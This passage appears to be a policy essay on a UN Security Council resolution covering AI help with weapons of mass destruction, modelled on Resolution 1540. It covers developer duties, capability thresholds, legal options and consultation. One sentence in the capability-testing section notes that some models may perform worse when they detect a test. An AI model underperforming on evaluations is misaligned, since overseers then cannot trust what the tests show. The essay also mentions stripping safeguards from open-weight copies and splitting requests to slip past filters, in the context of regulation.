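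The duty to protect models from theft covers their trained parameters, or weights. Under the European Commission's code, companies must guard against attackers including a team roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A resolution on non-state actors would target much the same adversary. Companies must also keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights as appropriate and run background checks on staff who might get access to them. A legislature could turn these measures into law fairly easily, since they resemble the duty in Resolution 1540 to account for and secure dangerous materials.

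A resolution would have to specify when developers may publish a model's weights at all, and governments will find that much harder to agree on than encryption. The code's security duties end when a company publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model that is weaker than one anyone can already download. Both exceptions are sensible, because there is no point in guarding a model when anyone can download it or a stronger one. But in a worldwide system, if one government let a company publish a dangerous model, the other governments' duty to guard comparable models would lose its purpose.

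Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that governments track advanced AI chips as they track fissile material. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", a term they use for small pariah states as well as terrorists. Large numbers of chips matter most for training a frontier model, but a small group that wants help with a weapon needs only access to a trained model. Chip tracking therefore suits an agreement between states better than a resolution on non-state actors.

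### From design to material, and incident reports

*Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (Weiner, Braun and colleagues, 2007) describes expertise as perhaps the most critical thing a terrorist group needs for a weapon, and the hardest to control. A capable AI model makes expertise even harder to control, which strengthens the case for controls at the point where a design becomes a physical object. In biology, this step often takes place at a company that makes DNA to order.

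A legislature would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to compare each order with known sequences of concern, check who the customer is, keep records, and refuse or report suspicious orders. Sellers of desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA would need a similar duty. The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois do not cover this screening. A 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding but did not require it of every company, and a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

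AI also makes screening less reliable, because a design tool may propose a sequence that looks unlike any on the list but has the same effect as one of them. A statute should therefore state the aim and let a regulator update the method. The great advantage of a screening duty is that nobody has to decide which AI models are dangerous, because the duty applies whichever model the customer used, if any. Governments could begin without a new resolution by adding the relevant equipment and materials to the national control lists on which paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 relies.

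Existing laws on incident reporting suit accidents better than weapons. The European Commission's code gives companies two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

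Suppose a company's filters stop a user who has spent weeks asking for help with a pathogen. None of the code's deadlines clearly applies, because nobody has died and nothing has been damaged. Under the code this would probably be a "near miss", which companies must take into account in their own risk assessments. For a WMD resolution, it may be the most important kind of event to report. A legislature would have to define incidents to include credible attempts, require a report within hours or days, and name an agency that could warn other governments. It would also need to protect the many users who ask alarming questions for innocent reasons. Regulators do follow up on incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

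### What "appropriate effective" leaves to governments

The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540. A drafter of a resolution on AI-enabled weapons would be tempted to reuse it because it made Resolution 1540 easier to accept. In the 2004 debate, France described the text as setting goals while leaving each state free to choose measures and penalties that suited its circumstances (van Ham and Bosch, 2007, *Global Non-Proliferation and Counter-Terrorism*). States are also free to choose their control lists. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the 1540 Committee does not endorse or require any list, and each state may adopt the ones it considers appropriate.

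The phrase sets some limits. States must "adopt and enforce" laws, so a government is in breach if it has no law or never enforces the one it passed.

Beyond that, the same words in an AI resolution would leave each government to decide which agency is in charge, what counts as an adequate test, how heavy the penalties are and which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Three governments could all report that they had complied even if one relied on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, another licensed every powerful model, and the third pointed to its existing criminal code because it has no developers.

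Such variation does less damage in rules on storing pathogens, because a careless laboratory can lose only the pathogens it holds. A single lenient country can defeat a rule on open-weight models, because a model released there can be downloaded elsewhere. An AI resolution would therefore need to set a minimum standard in its own text and apply the phrase "appropriate effective" only to how a state meets that standard.

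### Four ways to define a covered capability

The duties on developers apply to covered capabilities, meaning AI capabilities that give material help towards a WMD, so somebody has to decide which models have them. Every available method flags some harmless models or people and misses some dangerous ones.

**Computing power** is the easiest to measure. Laws define it as the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total exceeds 10^25. California's threshold is 10^26. A company can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply.

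But the figure measures the computing power used to train a model, and a model can take a great deal of it to train without being any use to a weapon-maker. The EU's threshold has also quickly become outdated. The chairs of the European Commission's code drafted the code assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

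The threshold also misses dangerous models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less computing power. Specialised biological tools may need far less still. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company may argue that its model does not belong in the category, and that the Commission may add a model that falls below the threshold. The Council would have to create some such procedure for correcting errors, because a number written into a resolution would be as hard to change as the rest of the text.

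**Test results** are the closest measure of what would worry the Council, but a test of textbook knowledge can flag a model that offers nothing beyond a good library. Testers can also miss a capability that a more persistent user would draw out, and some models may perform worse when they detect a test. A model that passes may become more dangerous later, when someone connects it to better tools. The Council could not publish the test in full, because detailed questions and pass marks would help people with harmful aims. The methods are still unsettled enough that in 2025 the Commission's research centre published an outside study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025).

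**The type of model or training data** is easier to use as a guide. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule like this covers tools for designing vaccines, crops and industrial enzymes, most of which pose little danger. It misses a chatbot that learned biology from ordinary text, and a developer could avoid it by mixing in other data. The EU's rules, by contrast, would usually miss a tool that produces only protein sequences. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that exceeds 10^23 operations and generates language, or images or video from text.

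The user's intent is the proper basis for punishing a person, though it can be misjudged because safety testers and journalists sometimes ask a model the same questions a terrorist would. It does not work as a basis for regulating developers, because they must decide on safeguards before they have any users. A careful terrorist can also split a request into innocent-looking pieces, or run an open-weight model on a private computer where no company sees the questions.

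The best solution is probably to use different definitions for different duties. Intent or knowledge would define the crime, and test results would trigger the duties to secure a model and restrict access to it. Computing power and biological training data would serve only to identify the developers who must run the tests. The EU's AI Act already mixes definitions in a similar way. Its code of practice also offers useful wording for the harm, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

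### An illustrative paragraph and four test cases

The paragraph below is the author's own illustration. No government has proposed it.

> *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws which require any person or public body that develops, modifies or hosts an AI model within their jurisdiction:
>
> (a) to test, before giving others access, whether the model gives material help towards making or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, beyond what a person could obtain without AI; and
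>
> (b) if the model does, to keep its parameters secure and to withhold such help from anyone whose identity and lawful purpose the person or body has not checked.

Read literally, the paragraph would require anyone who adapts a small translation model, even a hobbyist, to test it for weapons knowledge. The word "appropriate" would let governments exempt models plainly too weak to matter, and most would have to do so, but they would not all set the same threshold.

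**An open-weight general model.** The developer may legally publish the weights only if the tests find no material help, because a developer cannot check the identity of everyone who downloads them, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. This rule is stricter than EU law. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties also apply to open-source models, but its code of practice does not automatically ban publishing a model that tests positive.

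The words "without AI" are important because they prevent a developer from arguing that a new model adds nothing to the dangerous ones already in circulation. If that argument were allowed, each release would weaken the rule further. The drawback is that the law may forbid a new model that adds nothing, while the older models stay online. States also cannot use the paragraph to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

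The paragraph would cover a specialised biological design tool even if a university trained it with too little computing power to meet the EU's threshold. But it does not specify whom the tool must help. A trained biologist may gain a great deal from a tool that a novice may be unable to use, so a government that tested only with novices would find most such tools harmless. The Council could add "whatever the person's training", but many more research tools would then need restricted access, and small laboratories would have to check the credentials of every outside user. For these tools, screening DNA orders may achieve more while hindering research less.

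Suppose a company in one country publishes a model that passed its tests. Someone in a second country fine-tunes it on specialised data, giving it a covered capability, and rents server space for it in a third. According to the European Commission, EU rules treat the person who modified the model as a new provider only if the extra training used more than a third of the original computing power. Dangerous changes may need much less. The illustrative paragraph has no such threshold and binds both the person who modified the model and the company that hosts it. The third country could not use the fact that it had never signed a treaty as an excuse.

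This is the strongest argument for using a resolution, but it holds only if the third country can find the server and has officials who know what to look for. If users pass the model directly from one computer to another, there is no host to regulate. The paragraph also does not require the user's own government to block foreign sites. Adding that requirement would encourage governments to filter far more than weapons-related content.

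A government laboratory that studies defences against biological weapons may have good reason to build a model with a covered capability. The words "or public body" require it to secure the weights and check who uses the model, but do not forbid the work. This follows Resolution 1540, which does not count a laboratory acting under a state's lawful authority as a non-state actor. An employee who secretly sold a copy would be acting without that authority, and could be guilty of the crime of supplying AI for a weapon if they knew the buyer's purpose.

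Without those three words, governments could exempt their own most dangerous models. The EU's proposal for the AI Act left out the military, as Punzi notes, and so does the final Act. Even with the three words, the paragraph has a gap, because each government decides which purposes are lawful. A government that wanted to shelter a private weapons project could give it official status, and would then have to protect the project's files. The weapons treaties might still forbid the project, but only for states that have joined them.

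## Expanding Resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution

There are three ways to apply the duties described above to states. The 1540 Committee could state in guidance that existing duties already extend to AI. The Council could add AI to Resolution 1540 in a follow-on resolution, or pass a separate AI resolution with its own committee. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long the Council and the Committee have taken to do similar work.

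| | Committee guidance | Follow-on resolution | Separate resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | All 15 Committee members | Nine Council members, with no veto | Nine Council members, with no veto |
| Likely time | Two to three years, less for a short note | One to two years, if the 2027 review leads to it | Months once the permanent members agree |
| What would bind | Only the duties already in Resolution 1540 | Any new duty that the Council "decides" | Any duty that the Council "decides", with definitions written for AI |
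| Who would supervise | The 1540 Committee | The 1540 Committee, with more to do | A new committee and new experts |
| Main danger | Governments dispute or ignore it | Bargaining weakens the existing text | Deadlock, or a committee without staff |

### What earlier follow-on resolutions changed

The Council has revisited Resolution 1540 repeatedly, but the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have not changed since 2004. Most of the changes concern the Committee. Resolution 1673 (2006) extended its mandate by two years and Resolution 1810 (2008) by three. Resolution 1977 (2011) extended it by ten years, gave the Committee a formal Group of Experts and ordered periodic reviews of how states were carrying out their duties.

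Resolution 2325 resulted from one of these reviews. According to the United Nations (2016), the Council adopted it unanimously, endorsed the review, and called on states to strengthen their controls and report on time. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2663* (2022), also adopted unanimously, extended the Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. The Committee must carry out two more comprehensive reviews, the first before December 2027 and the second before the mandate comes up for renewal (United Nations, 2022). If the mandate lapsed, every state would still have to keep its laws and controls in place, but the Council would have no committee to monitor whether they did.

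UN News' *As UN takes stock of landmark resolution on weapons proliferation* reports that in 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, said Resolution 1540 "needs to be adaptable" to cheaper and easier ways of making weapons. The Council responded mildly in Resolution 2325, which called upon states to "take into account" the changing risk of proliferation and "rapid advances in science and technology" when implementing Resolution 1540. It also asked the Committee to "take note" of non-state actors' use of such advances, "where relevant". Resolution 2663 repeats both provisions in almost the same words.

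Neither provision requires states to control anything, even though the Council acted under Chapter VII both times. Another paragraph of Resolution 2325 came closer to AI by encouraging states to control intangible transfers of technology (such as files sent by email) and access to information that could be used for WMD. That description fits a dangerous model's output fairly well, but the paragraph is not binding because it only encourages states to act.

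The five earlier follow-on resolutions are ample precedent for a new one that mentions AI, but none of them added a duty to paragraphs 1 to 3 of Resolution 1540. Supporters cite them as proof that the Council can easily update Resolution 1540, but they don't show that it could easily add a new duty.

### Guidance from the 1540 Committee

The Committee has only recently begun to publish technical guidance. The UN 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025) lists its first voluntary technical reference guide, on national export controls, under 8 September 2025. The Council had adopted Resolution 2663, the basis for this work, almost three years earlier. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that the Committee's current work programme focuses on getting governments to use the guidance.

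An AI guide would be harder to write. Paragraph 3 plainly requires states to have export controls, so the Committee was helping them perform an undisputed duty. For AI, it would first have to establish that a duty exists. The resolution's definition of related materials covers "materials, equipment and technology", and in export control "technology" usually means the technical information needed to develop, make or use a particular item. Control lists normally treat software as a separate category. A general-purpose model, which may contain a great deal of chemical knowledge along with information on unrelated subjects, does not fit easily into either category. Punzi would therefore amend the resolution before writing guidelines.

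National control lists offer the best way around this problem, because the definition also covers technology that a state has put on its own list. The Committee could suggest that governments list the weights of certain models, which would bring those weights under the controls in paragraph 3. The United States took a similar step in January 2025, when it placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule exempted published weights, as export controls generally do for information in the public domain. Listing would therefore help keep a company's unreleased model from being sold to the wrong buyer, but would do little about open-weight models.

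Guidance could also confirm that paragraph 2 covers someone who uses a chatbot to build a weapon, and explain how controls on DNA synthesis equipment reduce the risk from AI. It could not require a developer to test a model before release. The guidance would be voluntary, so a government that disagreed with the Committee's reading could reject it.

Guidance can also be hard to agree on, despite its modest legal effect. The Committee works by consensus, so any member can block a guide, including elected members that have no veto in the Council. Laura Navalta, the British mission's disarmament expert, says in an interview published by UNODA that six versions of the Committee's 2025 work programme failed to win agreement. The 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because the drafters avoided subjects that might cause a dispute. AI guidance that asserted a new reading of paragraph 3 could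 cause such a dispute.

Some of the preparatory work is under way outside the Committee. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a workshop that the University of Warwick convened in London in September 2025, where AI researchers, export control specialists and officials discussed how technology affects the resolution. In June 2026 contributors to the project presented proposals for articles on the subject. The Committee could use this work without having commissioned it, which may suit members who do not want the Committee to take the lead.

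Guidance is the better choice when the aim is to help willing governments use powers they already have, or when a binding text has no chance of passing in the Council. It is a poor choice for countries that lack the underlying law, because they would have little to apply an AI guide to. For example, UNODA counts six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN as having export control legislation.

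### Adding AI to Resolution 1540

A follow-on resolution could create the missing duties and make them binding. In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, the Council already anticipates further decisions of this kind. The new text could rely on the existing finding of a threat to the peace and leave supervision with the 1540 Committee, which states know. By the March 2026 briefing, 157 states had named an official as the committee's point of contact.

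The comprehensive review is an obvious occasion to expand Resolution 1540 or adopt a new resolution. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee* reports that the Committee must also propose any revisions to its mandate by December 2027. Preparations began with a paper on procedure in December 2025, and the Committee asked states to update their information by the end of May 2026. A resolution adopted soon after the review could be in force in late 2027 or in 2028.

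The most recent evidence of what Council members want from this review comes from their annual meeting on the Committee, on 16 March 2026. The United States, that month's Council president, delivered the briefing because the Committee had no chair. All fifteen members said that Resolution 1540 was still relevant at a time of rapid technological change. Several stressed the Committee's role in helping states fill gaps, and noted that states differ in capacity and that developing countries in particular have limited access to technical assistance. They also said that national governments had the main responsibility. UNODA's summary of the meeting lists no proposal for new duties on AI.

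Britain went furthest in calling for a stronger text. MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, told the Council that the spread of new technology had made the threat more acute and that the review should produce recommendations "to strengthen the resolution". But the measures he wanted to strengthen were conventional: export controls, enforcement, control lists for dual-use goods, and assistance. He also complained that "unwarranted objections" were keeping the Committee's experts away from outreach events. Members that object to experts attending these events are unlikely to welcome their opinions on national AI laws.

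Russia has explained its resistance most openly. Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) quotes its warning that the Committee must not become "an invigilator, controller or judge". Russia also feared that the Group of Experts might gain powers to interfere in states' internal affairs, and both Russia and China have insisted that states should lead in carrying out the resolution. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations said in February 2022 that Russia, which had co-sponsored the resolution, remained fully committed to its goals and wanted to preserve its preventive character. Russia can support the resolution's duties while opposing checks on whether states meet them. That opposition matters more for AI, because a committee judging whether a state's model testing was adequate would need to examine commercially and militarily sensitive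 systems.

Developing countries have other reasons for caution. Many have long suspected that export controls serve to keep advanced technology from them. To reassure them, the Council stated in the preamble to Resolution 1540 that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation. An obligation covering AI would revive this suspicion, since most of these countries depend on models that foreign companies build. They would also have to write more laws and reports with the same few officials.

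The last renewal shows how states can bargain over a follow-on resolution. In 2022 Mexico, which was drafting the text, wanted an operative paragraph on women's participation. Russia objected and circulated a rival draft that only renewed the mandate of the Committee and its experts. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), Mexico moved the disputed language to the preamble, Russia withdrew its draft, and the Council voted on Mexico's text alone. By then the Council had already given the Committee two short extensions. If a paragraph on participation required this concession, a paragraph obliging states to regulate one of the world's most valuable industries would probably require much larger ones.

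Concessions made to win support for an amendment might weaken the existing resolution. A reluctant government could demand limits on the Group of Experts, or a broad exception for "peaceful" technology that lawyers could later apply to centrifuges and pathogens as well. If the amendment passed and classed AI models as related materials, a state could argue that they were not covered before, and that other new technologies are not covered until the Council names them too. If the amendment failed, opponents could cite its failure as evidence that the existing duties do not cover AI.

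Drafters could reduce these risks by reaffirming paragraphs 1 to 3 unchanged, adding the AI duty in a new paragraph, and stating that the addition does not narrow any existing obligation. Keeping the text separate from any renewal of the Committee's mandate would also be wise, because the current mandate runs to 2032 and the Committee will continue until then even if an AI draft fails. If the Council negotiated the two together in 2032, opponents of the AI duty could refuse to renew the mandate unless the duty was dropped.

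A follow-on resolution is therefore the better choice if the Council wants one or two narrow duties that closely resemble existing ones, such as securing the weights of models with a covered capability. The permanent members also need to agree, before anyone circulates a draft, not to reopen the rest of Resolution 1540.

### A separate AI resolution

A separate resolution would let the Council write rules specifically for AI. The Council could define the covered capabilities, set a minimum standard for testing, specify when developers may publish model weights, and require reports of serious attempts at misuse. These duties have no close counterpart in Resolution 1540, and adding them to a text about related materials would make its definitions either very long or very vague. The Council could also give the AI duties an expiry date or a fixed review date, which would reduce the risk of setting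 permanent rules for a technology that changes every few months. Negotiating a separate text would also largely keep Resolution 1540 out of the bargaining.

The Council would have to make a new Article 39 finding, though for AI-assisted acquisition of WMD this should be the easiest part. It would also need to settle the overlap with Resolution 1540. If a terrorist group designed a toxin with an AI model and ordered the ingredients from abroad, the border controls would fall under Resolution 1540 and the model's safeguards under the new resolution, so two committees might question the same government about the same case. The new resolution should name the lead committee and, like paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, leave the weapons treaties untouched.

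How quickly the Council could adopt a resolution depends almost entirely on the permanent members. If they agreed on the substance, the Council could probably adopt the text within months, as it did in 2004. If they didn't, drafting a new text may only give them more to argue about. Negotiations about terrorists and pathogens could spread to military AI, chip controls or the release of frontier models, and each added topic would give some permanent member a reason to veto the resolution.

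Even if the Council adopted a resolution, it might supervise it weakly, since it has had trouble running the existing 1540 Committee. That committee had no elected chair in 2025 until about June. In March 2026, Security Council Report (2026) found that only six of the nine posts in the committee's Group of Experts were filled and that members were still considering the three vacancies. Cuts to UN staff have also lengthened translation times. An AI committee would draw on the same pool of ambassadors and the same shrinking budget. It would also need experts who can judge a model evaluation, a skill for which AI companies pay far more than the UN does.

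The Council could avoid part of this problem by adopting a separate resolution and asking the 1540 Committee to monitor its implementation, with a few AI specialists added to the Group of Experts. It did something similar in 2005, when it asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor a new resolution on incitement to terrorism. This would let the same people consider questions about AI models and weapons-related materials, without creating a second bureaucracy. But a dispute over AI could delay the Committee's ordinary work on export controls and laboratory security, because its members must agree on both.

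On balance, a separate resolution is the best legal form for substantial duties on developers, and having the existing Committee supervise them is the most practical way to start. Both depend on the United States and China agreeing on what developers must do. If the Council wanted to address risks beyond WMD, such as loss of human control, a separate resolution would be the only sensible option, but it would be much harder to show that those risks are a threat to the peace.

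Guidance could come first, since it requires no Council vote and the 2027 review will show where national laws fall short. But if the Committee announced that Resolution 1540 already covers AI, governments opposed to new duties would cite this in later negotiations as proof that no further resolution was necessary. The guidance should therefore cover only what the present text supports, mainly the criminal prohibition and controls on listed technology, and explicitly leave the testing and release of general-purpose models to be settled elsewhere.

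## Consultation before adoption and what it does for legitimacy

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after it was first publicly proposed. The permanent members spent most of that time negotiating among themselves. The ten elected members then had five weeks to consider the draft, and the other 176 UN members had one formal debate, six days before the vote. Many governments accepted the resolution's aim but disliked how the Council had produced it. Sponsors of an AI resolution would have to decide how much of this procedure to repeat.

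### The bargain among the permanent members

In his speech of 23 September 2003, President Bush asked the Council to make every state criminalise the proliferation of WMD, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. He also offered American help with drafting the laws. Britain had been working on a similar idea. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Merav Datan, 2005), which traces the negotiations draft by draft, reports that Britain had already suggested a counter-proliferation committee to its EU partners, drawing on experience with the Counter-Terrorism Committee.

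Early drafts circulated among the five permanent members from October, and new versions sometimes followed every three or four days. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States took nearly three months to write its original proposal and another three to win over China, France, Russia and Britain.

China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and it objected mainly to the word "interdict". The December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to proliferation. This echoed the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led coalition of states that had agreed to intercept suspicious cargoes at sea, in the air and on land. China distrusted the coalition and agreed to the text only after the drafters removed the word. The final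 version calls for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", which is vague enough to include interception. The United States and China interpreted this phrase differently on the day of the vote. The United States praised the coalition as a valuable example of such action, while China stressed peaceful means and dialogue.

The five also strengthened the draft. Datan found that a reference to Chapter VII first appeared between 16 and 19 December, when it covered only the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. By January it covered every operative paragraph. The early drafts did not mention disarmament, so five nuclear powers were proposing new duties for every state without referring to their own arsenals. Datan thinks the Americans and British probably left disarmament out on purpose, expecting to concede it later.

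### Five weeks for everyone else

The United States formally presented the draft to the elected members on 24 March 2004 and suggested a vote by 31 March. An unnamed diplomat from one of the elected members complained, in a news agency report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that the permanent members had taken five months and that the elected members might need another five. The United States had a reason to hurry, because the Council presidency would pass from Germany in April to Pakistan, the member with the most serious objections, in May.

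The sponsors could probably have found the nine votes they needed quite easily, but they wanted consensus, which gave the elected members some leverage. Brazil circulated an alternative approach on 8 April and a set of amendments on 20 April. In a discussion paper reported by Dawn that month, Sweden, which was not on the Council, argued that the draft looked more like a treaty and that all the states concerned should negotiate it. Peace groups obtained early drafts and lobbied governments for a public debate. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland formally requested one.

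The Council held the meeting on 22 April 2004. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the president limited each to four minutes. The Philippine ambassador, who spoke first, argued for the meeting by saying, "Those who are bound should be heard." By Ahlström's count, most speakers supported the substance of the draft resolution, and most also had reservations about the procedure.

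The sharpest criticism came from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the major military alliances. Pakistan denied that the danger was imminent enough to be a threat to the peace, and said a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and said it would accept no outside standard on matters for its parliament. Indonesia held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Cuba feared the text would legitimise the boarding of foreign ships. Egypt was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of the month.

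South Africa's more practical objection was that, without an agreed list of controlled items, states would interpret the duties differently and the rules might reach hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. The same objection would apply equally to AI.

The non-aligned countries were divided. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time to negotiate one, and the Philippines became a co-sponsor.

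### What the objectors won

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by fifteen votes to none. Pakistan voted in favour and explained why in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). The sponsors had revised the draft three times and met most of Pakistan's main concerns. They added "henceforth" to the preamble so that the resolution would not apply to past events such as Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. They also made clear that no state had to join a treaty it had stayed out of, which mattered to Pakistan because it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

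The sponsors added two references to disarmament, one before the open debate and one after it. Both are in the preamble and create no duty. Germany had wanted disarmament in the operative paragraphs too.

The United States had at first resisted any follow-up committee. The March draft included one with a term of no more than six months, and the final text allowed up to two years. The longer term suited the EU and Canada, which wanted the committee to have enough time to be useful. Pakistan welcomed the words "no longer than two years" because they limited how long the committee could exist.

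China wanted a guarantee that all countries, especially developing ones, could use and share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. The preamble's assurance about peaceful cooperation partly met this demand, but it does not oblige any country to share technology.

The sponsors refused several other requests. Brazil, Algeria and Benin wanted Chapter VII to cover only the first three operative paragraphs, which would have brought the text closer to the draft of 19 December. The sponsors kept the whole resolution under Chapter VII, although they agreed to Pakistan's request to group the binding paragraphs together. They also did not accept Algeria's request for a call for an early treaty on the subject or Germany's for explicit language on verification.

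Consultation hardly changed the main duties. The draft of 16 December already contained most of the opening of paragraph 3, on domestic controls. Consultation mainly gave governments assurances about what the resolution would not do. The sponsors gave up little by offering these assurances, which still helped persuade a doubtful Council to adopt the resolution unanimously.

### The much faster adoption of Resolution 1373

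The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. The meeting ended at 10 p.m., and no member made a statement after the vote (UN Security Council, 2001). The Council asked every state to report within 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001).

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 faster than Resolution 1540, but the process was more consultative than that suggests. Datan argues that Resolution 1373 had a political legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked because it drew on the negotiated 1999 convention on terrorist financing. An AI resolution would have no such treaty behind it, so if the Council adopted it as quickly as Resolution 1373, most governments would have had no say at any stage.

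### How legitimacy costs arise

The Council loses legitimacy, meaning states' acceptance and willing compliance, when it binds them to rules they had no part in making. The loss can be large even if no government openly disobeys, because the Council depends on national officials to do almost all the work. A justice ministry with many bills waiting can easily delay one that nobody in the government asked for, and the report to the Council is then late. When officials do draft the law, words such as "appropriate" let them choose the narrowest version they can defend. Later, when the mandate comes up for renewal or another body wants to build on it, the same government can object to the staff, the budget or even a mention of the resolution.

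The best evidence is for this last effect. In 2009 the Council adopted Resolution 1887, on nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement judged that the resolution did not adequately reflect its views and, according to NTI's *UN Security Council*, insisted on keeping references to it out of draft resolutions in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and out of the final document of the 2010 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 1540 had a milder version of this problem. Reaching Critical Will records that Indonesia was still questioning the Council's legislative role at a debate in February 2007, and that Cuba was still complaining of "deliberately ambiguous provisions".

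Even this evidence is mixed. The non-aligned states objected to the content of Resolution 1887 as well as to the Council's role, so better consultation might not have satisfied them. And in late 2004 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a text on terrorism and WMD that referred to Resolution 1540. Its sponsors included India, which had been one of the fiercest critics of Resolution 1540 that April.

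The evidence on reporting is weaker. Many first reports under Resolution 1540 were late, but several governments said in 2007 that small states found reporting difficult. Resolution 1373 fits the theory poorly, because every UN member submitted a first report within about two years even though the Council had adopted the resolution in a hurry. The memory of the September 11 attacks and American pressure probably mattered more than how the resolution was adopted.

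The claim that states excluded from drafting a resolution pass narrow laws to implement it rests mostly on what diplomats said their states would do. After voting for Resolution 1540, Pakistan announced that it would accept no inspections of its nuclear facilities, but it would surely have said the same about a treaty. A fairer test would compare the laws of states that helped draft the resolution with those of states that had similar resources but no part in the drafting.

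Consultation would therefore probably reduce later disputes about an AI mandate, but it is less certain to speed up national legislation. Sponsors should prefer forms of consultation that also improve the text or help states carry out the resolution.

### Consulting before and during the drafting

Sponsors could first seek a General Assembly resolution. Before the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, the Assembly had adopted by consensus two India-led resolutions on keeping WMD from terrorists. India described the Council's debate as their logical continuation but still objected to the Council making law. An Assembly resolution on AI could therefore establish that governments see a common danger, but it would not mean that they consent to binding rules. Since the Assembly adopts most of its security resolutions between October and December, this step could delay a Council resolution by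 up to a year. Sponsors would also have to negotiate with all 193 members, many of whom would want to discuss military AI or access to technology. The United States and Russia have voted against Assembly resolutions on military AI, and another such vote would show everyone that a veto was likely.

The Council could also ask for evidence from the **UN scientific panel on AI**. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the decision to create the panel among the main steps that UN members took on civilian AI in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that assesses research without prescribing policy. They present the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers that the General Assembly created at the same time. The forum plans to meet in Geneva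 in 2026 and New York in 2027.

A finding by this panel would probably persuade more developing countries than an American or British intelligence briefing would. In 2004 Pakistan could dispute the urgency of the threat partly because the sponsors were also the main source of the warnings. But the next yearly report could be many months away, and a special study would also take time. The panel works mainly from existing research, while much of the best evidence on weapons is in tests that developers do not publish in full. Some governments could also say that weapons are outside the panel's remit because it focuses on civilian AI. If the panel found the evidence weak, the sponsors would have to accept lighter duties or wait.

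Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on a UN advisory body, notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. Many of the others might have little to say about model testing in a Security Council debate. This problem was smaller in 2004, when most governments had at least some officials who knew the weapons treaties. A Global Dialogue session on AI and WMD could help by giving these states time to prepare, although it could not negotiate a Council text.

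**Drafting with elected members** would correct the most resented feature of the 2004 process. A permanent member could share the drafting from the first version with an elected member from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The elected members have some power to demand this, because a resolution fails if seven of the ten withhold their votes, even with all five permanent members in favour. Involving them early would add weeks or months and make it harder for Washington and Beijing to exchange private concessions. Five elected members leave the Council every December, so a long negotiation would lose some of the people who knew it best.

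An open debate takes only a day, but it is of limited use if the vote follows within the week. The sponsors of an AI resolution could publish the draft, brief each regional group, hold the debate and then wait six weeks before the vote. They could also publish a table of the proposals they received, with a reason for each refusal. The main risk is that consultation would add other issues to the resolution. Britain warned in 2004 that adding too many could cause deadlock, so the sponsors would have to say at the start that the resolution covers only AI help with WMD.

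### Concessions in the text itself

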